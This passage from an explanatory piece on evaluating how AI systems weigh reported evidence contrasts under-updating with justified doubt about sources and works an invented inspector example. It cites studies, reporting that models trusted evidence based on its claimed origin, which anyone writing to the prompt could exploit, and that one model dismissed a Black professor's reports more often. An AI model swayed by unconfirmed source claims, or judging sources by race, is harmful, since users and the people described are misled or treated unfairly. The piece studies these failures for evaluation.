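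The test should score answers in the same format that the finished product will use. When Shao and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 not to show its reasoning, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of almost exactly correct answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an evaluator tests a system that will weigh reports from field inspectors. After one "red" draw from a 70/30 bag, the system's median answer is 62 percent, while the benchmark is 70 percent. The system therefore shifts by 0.49 in log-odds instead of 0.85, an accuracy ratio of 0.58.

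Allowing for change or copying cannot explain this, because neither affects a first report from even odds. The evaluator is left with two candidates. One is an under-updater with a fixed ratio of 0.58. The other is a doubter who starts out thinking that the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, a belief worth ten checked calls. Both predict 62 percent, so the evaluator works out what each would do in other situations and then collects the system's answers:

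| Situation | Under-updater (percent) | Doubter (percent) | System's median answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "red", 70/30 bags | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| One "red", 99/1 bags | 93 | 79 | 81 |
| One "red", 70/30 bags, after 100 checked calls that were all right | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| One "red", 70/30 bags, after 100 checked calls of which 60 were right | 62 | 55 | 56 |
| One "red", 70/30 bags, which a second assistant repeats without looking | 73 | 62 | 71 |

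The three middle rows are strong evidence that the system doubts the source. The system trusts the assistant more after a good record and less after a bad one, by about the right amounts. In the last row, the system makes a separate error by counting a known copy almost as if it were a new report.

The evaluator also presents eight reds and four blues in two orders. The system ends at 86 percent when the blues come last and 85 percent when they come first, so it does not appear to allow for change. That is correct here because nobody swaps the bags, but the evaluator still has to test the system in a setting where someone does.

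Finally, the evaluator checks a sample of the inspectors' past reports and finds that 95 percent were right. With 70/30 bags, one report of that reliability justifies 68 percent confidence. The system's initial 62 percent is therefore too cautious for this job, although its answers are coherent and respond to evidence.

The small first update is a hedge, and the system needs better information. The developers should give it the inspectors' track records and separately train it to recognise copied reports. Training it to make larger updates on every report would make the copying error worse.

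### Ways to misread the results

A system may hold the right belief but report a probability closer to 50 percent. If it reports only 40 percent of its true log-odds, its answers will match the under-updater's on any sequence of chips that starts from even odds. To separate the two, the evaluator can tell each system that the mostly red bag has a 90 percent chance of being in use and ask for the probability before any draw. The under-updater will answer 90 percent, while the hedging system will answer 71 percent.

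Systems may also disbelieve or misunderstand what the evaluator tells them. Li and colleagues gave models a figure for a coin's chance of heads and said the source had been accurate either 95 or 55 percent of the time. A sensible reasoner should trust the less reliable source less from the start, and reject its figure once the flips contradict it. Of the six models tested this way, only Qwen3-32B did both. An evaluator can check whether a system has accepted a statement by asking it to predict the next observation, or by letting it confirm the statement through experience.

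Accepting every statement is no better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed how much weight they gave to evidence based on its claimed origin, even when nothing confirmed the claim. Anyone who can write to the prompt could exploit this. A test of certification should therefore include a source that claims to be certified but offers no confirmation.

A system's stated reasons may have little to do with its answer. In the study by Arnold and colleagues, models that cited a missing track record as their reason chose reliabilities anywhere from 0.5 to 1. An evaluator can test a stated reason by removing it. For example, if a missing track record caused the caution, supplying one should change the answer.

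Averages can hide opposite errors. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna dismissed reports from a Black male professor in 27 percent of sessions and from a white male professor in 10 percent. It trusted the Black professor more when it did assess him, so both averaged 0.77. An average belief weight can mislead in the same way. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a summary and asked about the next 100 flips, 74 percent of its answers repeated the old proportion and ignored the new flips. Its average weight of 100 came from a mixture of answers, few of which may have been close to 100. Evaluators should look at the full spread of answers before fitting anything to the mean.

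### The cost of each mistake

An evaluator who mistakes a hedge for an error may train away useful caution. Suppose a system answers 62 percent after one "red" from an unfamiliar source, and developers train it to say 70. The training helps if the source is right 95 percent of the time, because the correct answer is then 68, but does harm if the source is right only 60 percent of the time, because the correct answer is then 54. Measured by squared error, the harm from one less reliable source is six times the benefit from one more reliable source. The training therefore makes the system worse overall if more than one in seven sources is the less reliable kind.

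A laboratory test that uses only honest reports will never show this harm. The scores will improve during training, and the damage will appear when the system is given reports from unreliable sources.

The opposite mistake is to excuse a system that fails to use its evidence. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, Luna's answers reflected only about 28 percent of the evidence's weight on average, and more than half of them repeated the starting probability. Its weighting did not detectably change with how closely the reports' errors were related, although the prompt gave that figure. It would be wrong to call this caution, at least in how Luna handled overlap between reports.

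Such insensitivity can cause long delays. With 70/30 bags, four reds in a row justify more than 95 percent confidence, but a listener with an accuracy ratio of 0.28 would need 13 to pass 95 percent. If each red were a warning about a failing machine, the listener would wait for nine more warnings before becoming that confident. The error is also easy to overlook because a moderate answer seems prudent.

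Which mistake is worse depends on how common poor sources and sudden changes are, and on how much harm a delay does. When the test doesn't show whether the system is hedging or making an error, developers can start by giving it track records, dates and the origins of its reports. A system that was hedging will make better updates with this information. If its answers stay the same, the developers have good evidence that it was not hedging. Because they have not yet retrained the system, they have not removed anything useful.
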